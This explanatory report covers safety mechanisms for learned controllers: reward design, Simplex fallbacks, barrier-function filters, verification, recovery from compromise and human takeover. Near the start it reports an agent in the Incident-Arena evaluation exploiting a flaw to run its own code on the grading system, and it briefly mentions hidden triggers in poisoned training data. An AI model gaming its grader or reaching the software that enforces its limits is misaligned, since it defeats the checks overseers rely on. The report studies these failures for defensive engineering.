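Careful reward design reduces reward hacking. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, examined 15,247 training episodes in 15 simulated environments and found that its frequency depended strongly on how closely the reward matched the true goal. But *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that nobody can rule out reward hacking without restricting what the controller may do or how far training may optimise it. Rieger's ranking of goals is one such restriction. If pressure always comes first, no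 amount of saved energy can make up for losing it. But the ranking can only include goals that someone thought to list.

General-purpose AI agents add another difficulty because they can look for loopholes outside their task. A learned valve controller can only send the valve a number, but an agent with access to a computer can run programs, open files and use any passwords it finds. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests how reliably agents repair faults, reports that in an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the system that graded it. On a plant's network, an agent like this would resemble an employee who ignores access rules. Resilient control considers insiders and intruders, so its advice to monitor security alongside the process still applies. But limits on valve positions or set points cannot contain an agent that can reach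 the software enforcing them.

### Rewarding resilience

A better reward might make a controller resilient, since a poor one can make it fragile. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues tested this in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). They simulated a first-order process, one of the simplest kinds, whose speed of response varied. Its measurements passed through an unreliable network that added noise, delayed data and lost some of it. Attacks also made the readings drift steadily, become much noisier or freeze at the last value.

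The learned part did not send commands directly. In some tests it adjusted the three constants of a PID controller at every step. In others it adjusted a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead using a model of the process, by changing how much weight the plan gave to accuracy and to smooth commands. The researchers compared four rewards, where e(k) is the error at step k, I(k) is the error accumulated so far, and α, κ and λ are constants:

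- Linear: −α |e(k)|
- Exponential: −(exp(α |e(k)|) − 1)
- Progressive: κ (e(k−1)² − e(k)²)
- Lyapunov: κ (V(k−1) − V(k)), where V(k) = e(k)² + λ I(k)²

The linear reward penalises errors in proportion to their size, and the exponential one penalises large errors much more heavily. The progressive reward is given for reducing the error. The fourth is named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed that a process will settle if some energy-like quantity V keeps falling until the process is at rest. All four rewards also penalise large or abrupt commands.

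The Lyapunov reward gave the most resilient controllers, followed by the exponential reward. Controllers trained with the progressive reward learned quickly but handled noise and delays less well, and the linear reward gave the worst results. The predictive controller with learned tuning was more resilient than the PID controller with learned tuning, but took longer to train. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, gave more consistent results than the other algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

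The progressive reward may be weak partly because a rise in error and the fall that follows cancel out. If the error jumps from 1 to 10 and then returns to 1, the reward is κ(1 − 100) for the first step and κ(100 − 1) for the second, which adds up to zero. A controller that holds the error at 1 also gets zero, so apart from the penalties on commands, the reward hardly discourages the jump. The Lyapunov reward cancels out in a similar way, but the jump also adds to the accumulated error, which keeps V higher afterwards.

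Rewarding a fall in V is much weaker than proving that V always falls. A proof would cover every state the process could reach, while training only makes a fall more likely in the situations included in the training. Garcés and colleagues give no stability guarantee and leave one to future work.

One of their measures of resilience also has a flaw. They define adaptive capacity as

AdC = 1 − (mean squared error after recovery / mean squared error before the attack)

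and cut it off at 0 and 1. Suppose the error before the attack is 4. A controller that recovers exactly has an error of 4 afterwards, so it scores 1 − 4/4 = 0. A controller that ends up with an error of 40 also scores 0. To score 0.5, a controller has to be twice as accurate after the attack as it was before. Garcés and colleagues interpret scores between 0 and 1 as partial recovery, with the error still higher than before the attack, but their formula gives 0 in every such case. Dividing the earlier error by the later one, with a maximum of 1, would give 1 for exact recovery and 0.1 for a tenfold increase.

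The Lyapunov reward's high scores on this index therefore mean that the error was lower after the attack than before it, perhaps because the controller had not settled when the attack began. The ranking of the rewards may still be right, because it is also based on tracking error and distance to operating limits. But the index differs from Rieger's adaptive capacity, which measures remaining margin rather than recovery.

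### An update that changed old behaviour

An update meant to improve a controller that works well can make it dangerous. Waymo's cars have long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. When a car had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, the software sometimes identified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children might still have been crossing. The feature caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the fault.

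The first known incident happened on 22 September 2025, about a week after the software had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a corrected version reached the last of the 3,067 affected cars on 17 November. The cars had received 12 citations but caused no collisions. Waymo's remedy was the same as Rieger's, to rank the goals. In the corrected software, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

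The problem continued despite the ranking. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency. A correct ranking does not help if the system is wrong about whether the rule applies.

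In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents took place after the fix, which shows that correcting one cause left others in place. The fix may still have made a difference, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and almost a year has passed since then.

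### When the error depends on the state

Resilient control could treat a learned controller's mistakes as one more disturbance. Rieger sorted disturbances by their effect on the loop, and a bad command from a neural network corrupts the loop's data just as a forged command does. The disturbance curve shows the loss of performance, whatever caused it. Treating mistakes this way is enough if the network's errors are limited in size and unrelated to the state of the process, but the errors often depend on that state.

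The surge tank shows why this matters. Let x be the number of cubic metres by which the volume is above or below half full. Each minute, a good controller removes half of this deviation:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5 x(k) = 0.5 x(k)

Suppose a learned controller does the same but always adds 0.1 cubic metres too much. The equation becomes x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + 0.1, and the tank settles 0.2 cubic metres above half full, which is harmless. Now suppose that the controller's error is 0.6 times the deviation:

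x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + 0.6 x(k) = 1.1 x(k)

The deviation now grows by 10% a minute. If it starts at 0.1 cubic metres, the controller's error is at first 0.06, smaller than the constant error that did no harm. After about 41 minutes, the tank overflows or runs dry. The size of an error at one moment is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The reversed error signal that did by far the most damage in the Sandia researchers' grid simulation is an extreme case of an error that makes the deviation grow.

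Bulusu similarly distinguishes attacks that add to a signal from attacks that change how the process behaves, for example by altering a drone's payload. The second kind can make a loop unstable without triggering monitors that check individual values until the situation is critical. An error proportional to the state has the same effect, because it changes the multiplier in the equation from 0.5 to 1.1.

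A proof that the error never exceeds 0.4 times the deviation would guarantee that the deviation shrinks by at least 10% a minute and that the tank always settles. Bulusu lists the lack of such guarantees for learned controllers as one of the main gaps in the field. Researchers who study misleading inputs mostly ignore what a wrong output does to the loop afterwards, while control theorists mostly assume a fixed controller that engineers can interpret. Existing methods can calculate how far a network's output can move when its input changes slightly, but extending them to a whole loop with a complicated physical process remains an open problem.

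A learned controller's errors are also systematic. Random errors in three gauges tend to cancel out, but a vote among three copies of the same network doesn't catch an error because all three make it. According to Waymo's filing, 100% of the affected cars had the school bus defect. The errors also tend to come when the system is already disturbed, since the unusual conditions that cause them are often disturbances in their own right. In the ventilation scenario, the blocked damper had already used up the building's safety margin when the network called for more cooling. An owner who tests the process against a damper failure and a bad set point separately would miss this combination.

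Rieger's remedy would have restrained the ventilation network because the pressure measurements showed that something was wrong. In the tank, a similar rule would not respond until the level was far from half full. A check on the controller's command could detect the error in the first minute, because the controller is adding liquid to a tank that is already slightly too full.

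## Can a simpler, checked controller keep a learned one within safe limits?

A simpler, checked controller can often keep a learned one within safe limits, but only if it has accurate data on the state of the process and always has a safe command available. It blocks or alters only the dangerous commands, so engineers can leave the learned controller in charge without knowing how it produces them. The idea is older than learned controllers, and its best record comes from fighter jets with human pilots.

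### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, which may be too complex to check fully, normally runs the process. The fallback controller is simple enough to check thoroughly. If the process approaches a state from which the fallback could not recover it, a switch gives the fallback control.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that has not been proven correct and a slow one that has. A computer can run the fast program, check that its output is sorted, and use the slow one if the check fails or time runs out, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

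A valve command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha proposed checking only where the command would take the process. If the fallback controller could recover from there, the switch lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a new, complex flight controller with a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

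*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, sets out Sha's argument against the alternative of having three teams write complex controllers that vote. In Sha's model, a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. If one team with the whole budget reaches 0.9, three teams with a third of the budget each reach only 0.73, and a majority vote among their controllers raises this to 0.82. A program a tenth as complex would reach 0.97 with a third of the budget. These figures come from a formula, not from real projects. If anything, they overstate the reliability of voting, because they assume that the three teams make unrelated mistakes.

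The main attraction for learned controllers is that the safety argument doesn't depend on the neural network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. An owner could retrain a cooling AI every day and keep the same checked fallback. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and they advise against the arrangement where a simple controller could do the job alone. The extra software costs money, can fail and gives attackers another target.

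### The recoverable set

The switch has to act before the process reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the process within its limits from then on. For a car approaching a wall, the fallback is full braking. If the brakes slow the car by *a* metres per second every second, a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall is in the recoverable set when

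v² ≤ 2ad

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres a second. If the switch to the fallback controller checks ten times a second, it should act when about 27 metres remain, because the car travels 2 metres between checks. Better brakes enlarge the set of states from which the fallback can stop the car in time, so that set depends on the fallback as well as on the process being controlled.

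Engineers can calculate the set in advance, or the computer can simulate the fallback from the predicted state before accepting each command. Calculating in advance leaves the running system little to compute, but it is impractical for complicated processes and usually gives a set smaller than the true one. Simulation can handle more complicated processes, but it needs more computing power and an accurate forecast. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds the same trade-off between caution and computing power in current methods.

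Simplex can keep a system within safe limits even when its learned controller is unstable. For example, the learned controller in the surge tank makes any deviation from half full grow by 10% a minute. If the fallback halves the deviation every minute, and the switch acts before the deviation passes 4 cubic metres, then a deviation of 0.1 cubic metres grows for about 38 minutes before the fallback takes over and reduces it.

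If the switch returns control to the learned controller immediately, the deviation grows again and the fallback has to take over about every eight minutes. The tank never overflows, but its volume keeps swinging between roughly 2 and 4 cubic metres from half full. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of switch unlatched. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition, such as an operator's approval, allows the return. Latching suits this tank better because the learned controller is faulty and will not improve by itself.

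### Safety filters

A switch replaces the whole command, which can be abrupt. A car whose safety system intervenes only with full braking is safe but unpleasant, and repeated switching wears out equipment. A safety filter instead changes the command only as much as safety requires.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every command to satisfy

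dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. The process may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. An older and stricter condition, dh/dt ≥ 0, never let the margin shrink at all. Under that rule, nobody could fill an empty tank.

Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the learned controller's request. If u* is the requested command, the filter solves

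minimise (u − u*)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the request already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For example, a storage tank might have a limit of 10 metres and a current level of 9. The barrier function is the remaining distance, h = 10 − level, and the filter limits the rate of rise to 0.2 times that distance per minute. If a learned controller's command would raise the level by 0.6 metres per minute, the filter cuts the rate to 0.2 because 1 metre is left. At a level of 9.5 metres, the filter allows only 0.1 metres per minute. The remaining distance after *t* minutes is at least e^(−0.2t) metres, which is always above zero, so the level stays below 10 metres.

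The condition also works outside the safe region. If a disturbance pushes the level to 10.5 metres, h is −0.5 and the filter requires the level to fall by at least 0.1 metres a minute. This helps with disturbances that the model leaves out, such as rain that adds up to 0.1 metres a minute. The level can then pass the limit by at most half a metre, because at 10.5 metres the required fall cancels out the rain. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a disturbed process stays within a somewhat larger region. To keep the level from passing 10 metres despite the rain, the owner of the tank could set the filter's limit at 9.5 metres and lose the use of the top half metre.

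None of this works if the equipment isn't strong enough. If a storm adds 0.3 metres a minute and the pumps can remove only 0.1, the level rises by 0.2 metres a minute whatever the filter does.

### A gauge that reads low

Suppose the level gauge reads 2 metres low. The true level is still 9 metres, but the filter receives a reading of 7, calculates that 3 metres remain and allows the learned controller's full command of 0.6 metres a minute.

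| Minutes | True level with an accurate gauge | True level with a gauge that reads 2 m low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 m | 9.00 m |
| 1 | 9.18 m | 9.54 m |
| 2 | 9.33 m | 9.99 m |
| 3 | 9.45 m | 10.35 m |
| 5 | 9.63 m | 10.90 m |

The true level passes 10 metres after about two minutes, and the filter would let it rise towards 12. The filter has worked as designed, but its mathematical guarantee holds only for the reading, which never passes 10.

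The guarantee therefore depends on state awareness in the sense of the 2009 definition. A filter that reads the tank's level from one gauge will act on any faulty or forged reading, so it should use an estimate that tolerates false readings from some sensors. Without such an estimate, the owner can protect the tank only by lowering the filter's limit to 8 metres, which gives up a fifth of the capacity.

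### Automatic recovery in fighter jets

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

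Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex design that uses simulation, with the pilot as the unchecked controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, and compares that path with a terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path would come within a safety margin of the ground. Using one manoeuvre that engineers had verified in advance reduced the computation needed and made the system easier for pilots to understand.

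Its designers ranked their goals as doing no harm, then not interfering, and only then preventing collisions. This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot said a single needless fly-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers aimed for the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start the manoeuvre, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

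DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which F-16s flew into the ground under control, killing 24 people. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in such crashes. All these figures come from organisations that built or bought the system. The saves are still convincing evidence in cases like the one in Arizona, where the unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft.

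The same protection would work if a neural network flew the jet. But Auto GCAS has an unusually easy task, because the ground stays where the map shows it and the sky above is nearly always empty. Even so, a navigation failure could make the automatic manoeuvre roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not activate when a system it relies on has failed.

### Filters on simulated grids

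*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a filter on learned controllers that switch lines in a simulated grid. The filter simulated each proposed action one step ahead and vetoed it if it would overload a line. In the stress test, a line failed and each controller had to keep a small grid running for 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 runs.

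| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no filter | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-layer learned, with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the survival time of the ordinary learned controller. Malik describes the line limits as hard constraints that hold whatever the controller does, but the filtered controller loaded a line to 114% of its limit, probably because the filter replaced a vetoed action with no action. After a line fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines, so doing nothing can also cause an overload. Sha's design avoids this by requiring a fallback that can recover the system.

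The two-layer controller, which chose from a short list of simple actions, hardly needed the filter. On a larger grid without forced failures, even the ordinary controller survived all 200 steps without a filter, with a maximum line loading of 88%. The study is small, has one author, and does not describe the variants entirely consistently, so the differences in the stress test are more reliable than the exact values.

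*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) tested barrier-function filters more rigorously, though on conventional controllers. The filter can also constrain a learned controller. In a simulation of the New England grid, it adjusted the voltage settings of generators. When demand rose by 15% within a second, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 but could not eliminate it, because it could change the settings only by a limited amount. When demand rose by 20% over two seconds, the grid collapsed without the filter but survived with it, although voltages again went outside their limits. When a generator was lost, the filter correctly did nothing, because the existing controls kept the frequency within its limits.

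These results are useful even though the filter did not prevent every violation. Slightly low voltages are much better than a blackout. But an owner who relied on the theorem would have expected no violations, and the theorem applies only where a permitted command exists.

Filters for grid frequency have to act quickly. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) presents filters for individual inverters that use only the local frequency and its rate of change. The filters contained frequency swings in detailed simulations, but the frequency could still pass its limit if a filter responded too slowly or its inverter had no power left. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) notes that calculating the rate of change from frequency readings amplifies measurement noise, and describes such filters as a potential research direction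 rather than established practice.

The closest industrial equivalent is the local check on commands from Google's cooling AI, but it tests set points without proving anything about how the process will behave.

### Proving a network safe in advance

Engineers could do without a filter if they could prove that the learned controller never sends a dangerous command. They can attempt this proof with a verification program, which calculates limits on a neural network's output for a range of inputs at once.

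Suppose a tiny network controls the storage tank at levels between 9 and 10 metres. One unit outputs 10 − level, another outputs level − 9, and the requested rise, in metres a minute, is 0.1 times their sum. The sum is always 1, so the request is always 0.1. A verifier that bounds each unit separately gets a maximum of 1 for each, so it can prove only that the request is at most 0.2. If the engineer needs a limit of 0.15, this proof fails even though the network is safe. The verifier can then split the range at 9.5 metres. In each half, one unit is at most 1 and the other at most 0.5, so their sum is at most 1.5 and the request is at most 0.15.

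Larger networks need many more splits. Units of this common type are either active or zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the work can still grow very quickly with network size. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers complete verification of entire realistic learned systems out of reach and recommends Simplex as a practical complement.

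To prove that the control loop stays within safe limits, engineers can use reachability analysis, which calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state the process could reach. Limiting the network's output is not enough to prove this. Researchers had applied reachability analysis to grid models with up to 30 connection points, and Albustami and colleagues extended it to a model with 39 connection points and a safety filter in the loop. For this analysis, they added a much milder disturbance, a 2% rise in demand. Neither the controllers nor the filter contained a neural network.

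Another approach is to prove that a Lyapunov function, V in the Lyapunov reward, always decreases, instead of only rewarding the network when it does. Mobility Engineering's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* describes neural network controllers for robots with this guarantee.

Networks that take camera images as input are harder to verify, no matter how large a network the verifier can handle. An engineer can precisely define "every level between 9 and 10 metres", but not "every image that contains a child".

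### Restarting a compromised controller

An intruder who takes over the learned controller can send the worst possible commands, and a filter on the same computer may not stop them. Stuxnet, for example, suspended the legitimate program. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback, and suggests building it into a dedicated chip that operating-system faults cannot affect. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* instead divides one processor into a normal and a secure environment. This is cheaper than separate hardware, but its safety depends on the software that separates the two environments.

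Another defence is to restart the controller from a trusted copy of its software. Staff at the Polish heating plant did this by hand when they reset their controllers and reloaded backups. An automatic restart is quicker, but the process has no trustworthy controller until it finishes. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate how long a process can tolerate this. With the rates of harm as positive numbers, their condition is

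r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … ≤ c

Here c is the safety margin before the attack. For each controller, r is the fastest rate at which false commands could use up the margin, and T is the time it takes to recover.

The storage tank at 9 metres has a margin of 1 metre. Suppose a compromised inlet controller could use up 0.25 metres of it per minute, and a compromised outlet controller 0.1 metres. If the inlet controller recovers in two minutes and the outlet controller in five, together they use up at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre, so the tank is just safe. The order and overlap of the attacks make no difference. If the owner runs the tank at 9.5 metres to store more, the recovery times have to halve.

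The condition assumes that attackers compromise each controller at most once before the process has time to regain its margin. This is a demanding assumption because a restart removes the intruder's program but not the weakness that let it in, so an attacker who can return within seconds could keep the controller restarting indefinitely. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) address part of this problem with a base controller that can keep a process safe if it updates the actuators at least once after every restart. This helps only if the base controller can send its command before the attacker gets back in.

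A restart also doesn't fix the learned controller's own faults. If someone poisoned its training data, the trusted copy contains the same trigger. Checking commands with a filter on hardware the intruder cannot reach protects against both problems.

### When the process model is wrong

Filters and fallbacks depend on a model of the process, and events that cause a learned controller to err can also make that model wrong. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that the original Simplex design may fail after a physical fault, because the fault changes how the process behaves. In Rieger's ventilation scenario, a filter that relied on a model of the undamaged building would have been wrong at the same time as the network.

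Suppose, for example, that a car's filter calculates stopping distance as if the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, but a wet road allows only 4. At 20 metres a second, the filter begins to brake 25 metres from an obstacle, and the car hits it at 14 metres a second, or about 50 km/h.

Designers can assume the worst road conditions at all times, but the car then has to keep twice the distance even on dry days. They can also measure the recoverable set by experiment, which Foo's slides suggest for chemical processes that have no precise model. This takes many trials and covers only the conditions tested. Wang and colleagues responded with a version of Simplex designed to handle physical failures as well as software ones.

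Some researchers train the filter too, without a hand-written model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a network for keeping the process within its limits and penalises it for changing commands unnecessarily. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a simulator to train neural networks that approximate the recoverable set and the fallback. Training makes filters possible for processes too complicated for hand calculation. But unless engineers can verify the trained filter, they face the same questions about its failures as about the learned controller's, and two networks trained in the same simulator may share the simulator's errors.

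### Filters that intervene too often

A filter that accounts for bad sensors, wet roads and slow computers may leave the learned controller little freedom to act. However, Foo argues in slides that the high-performance controller normally works in a smaller region than the fallback can handle, so the two rarely conflict. This is plausible for a controller built to hold a process steady. A controller trained to save money is more likely to conflict with the fallback, because the cheapest way to run a process is often close to a limit. Google accepted this tradeoff between savings and safety with its cooling AI.

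Better information can reduce needless interventions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets a car's learned perception software and its checked safety software exchange information about obstacles, while earlier designs allowed only limited communication between them. The exchange must be designed carefully, because unchecked data can introduce errors into the checked software.

Counting how often a safety filter intervenes helps its owner notice changes while the filter is still keeping the system within safe limits. If a filter that used to act once a month starts acting every day, the controller, the process or the sensors have probably changed.

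### Busy roads and stressed grids

The hardest objection to answer is that some processes have no fallback that is both simple enough to check and good enough to rely on. The storage tank's fallback only needs to close a valve, but a car's has to find somewhere safe to stop, which means recognising lanes, vehicles and people, often with learned software. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensors for the backup, so that it is less likely to share the main software's errors. A lidar that detects any solid object in the car's path is much easier to check than a network that interprets a whole street, but it can't recognise a police officer waving the car on.

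*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most driving filters check only whether the car will hit something or leave the road in the next few moments, not whether it can still complete its trip. Even if every manoeuvre passes the filter, a car could get stuck in a closed lane or a whole fleet could come to a standstill.

On a grid, the fallback has to keep the power on with whatever equipment is left. Albustami and colleagues' filter failed to hold the voltage because it had too little control available, and a perfect controller with the same limits might also have failed.

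The best reply is to create room for recovery in advance. A car can drive more slowly where it cannot see far, and a grid operator can pay for reserves like those in the small grid that Phillips and colleagues analysed. These measures make a simple fallback good enough by keeping the process further from its limits, but they also make trips slower and electricity more expensive. Where owners won't accept that, they often name a human operator as the fallback. The operator then has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the process leaves the recoverable set, and the car 25 metres from an obstacle has already begun to leave it.

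## Can human operators take over when a learned controller fails?

Operators can take over from a failed learned controller when they have minutes to act and still know how to run the process. When a failure needs a response within seconds, people often notice it too late, and a controller that rarely fails gives them little reason to watch closely.

### The dispatcher and the door alarm

Resilient control treats people as a source of both adaptation and error, and Rieger's substation scenario includes both. The dispatcher distrusts a breaker reading and sends a crew, although the company's intrusion detection software has detected nothing. The crew sees signs of a break-in but leaves because the equipment looks undisturbed.

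Much of the failure comes from how the company divides its work. A separate group handles cyber security, so the dispatcher has neither the authority nor the data to investigate a possible break-in. Even if maintenance staff had turned the door alarm back on, it might not have helped much, because dispatchers tend to treat such alarms as a low-priority nuisance. When the intruder cuts the city's power a week later, a different crew is on shift and first learns of the trouble from customers' phone calls.

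Rieger wanted operators to take part in the response to cyber attacks. An operator who knows that a reading is forged can leave the set points alone, and waiting can sometimes prevent the worst outcome. But operator training often covers only a defined list of abnormal events and leaves everything else to engineers. Resilient control therefore depends on operators to improvise, even though their jobs may not give them the knowledge or authority to do so.

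### Bainbridge's argument

Automation can also weaken operators' ability to improvise. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens in process plants and cockpits. In this account, designers consider operators unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible, which leaves people with the hardest cases, those the designers could not work out how to automate.

Taking over from a failed controller requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions. After years of watching an automatic system, the same operator may make the process swing back and forth around the target, as a beginner does. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people develop it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their staff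 had learned under manual control, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Operators also need an up-to-date understanding of the process. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. A takeover also calls for more skill than an ordinary shift, because it usually means something has gone wrong.

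Human monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A good controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until the controller can no longer do so.

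Owners install automatic control because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that if operators must follow those decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they understand and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

A neural network makes this last problem worse because engineers cannot read its rule even with plenty of time. An unfamiliar valve movement, like those that worried the operators at Yokkaichi, may be an improvement or a mistake.

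According to Bainbridge, people can be impressive problem solvers in an emergency when they are not under time pressure. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study that divided the work similarly, with automation handling time-critical failures and people handling most others.

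### Takeover times in cars

Researchers have often measured how quickly people take over from automated cars. Some of these cars drive themselves until they reach a limit, then signal the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

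One analysis they cite covers 520 cases and gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 83 metres. Individual studies' averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the drivers, their distractions and the urgency. Another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, works out at an average of 1.14 seconds. Within a study, most drivers react fairly quickly but some take much longer, so a car designed around the average would not give slower drivers enough time.

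Drivers also need more time to take over fully after they first turn the wheel. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but some studies found that drivers still had a poor grasp of what was happening around them after that time. Recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues compared these recommendations with measured takeover times and found that drivers needed an average of 6 seconds more after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels 264 metres in those 8.65 seconds. Drivers tend to overreact if they have less time, and they may dismiss the request to take over as a false alarm if they have much more.

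All these times are measured from the car's request for the driver to take over. A learned controller may fail without making that request if it encounters unfamiliar conditions or a trigger that someone hid in its training data. The driver then has to notice the failure unaided.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

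| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
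| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking violently in response to false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. It had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might have interfered.

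The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The average takeover in the driving studies took about as long, although Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should have made them faster. This operator was streaming a video on a phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked away for 26.5 seconds.

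The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. One operator who broke the rules is weak evidence about careful operators. But the NTSB also reviewed research on air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring, and found that people are consistently poor at noticing when automation fails, especially when failures are rare. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

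Uber also made the operator's job harder. Its cars had once carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Five months before the crash, after a new tablet had made recording easier, the company gave both jobs to one person. That person had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car video of operators.

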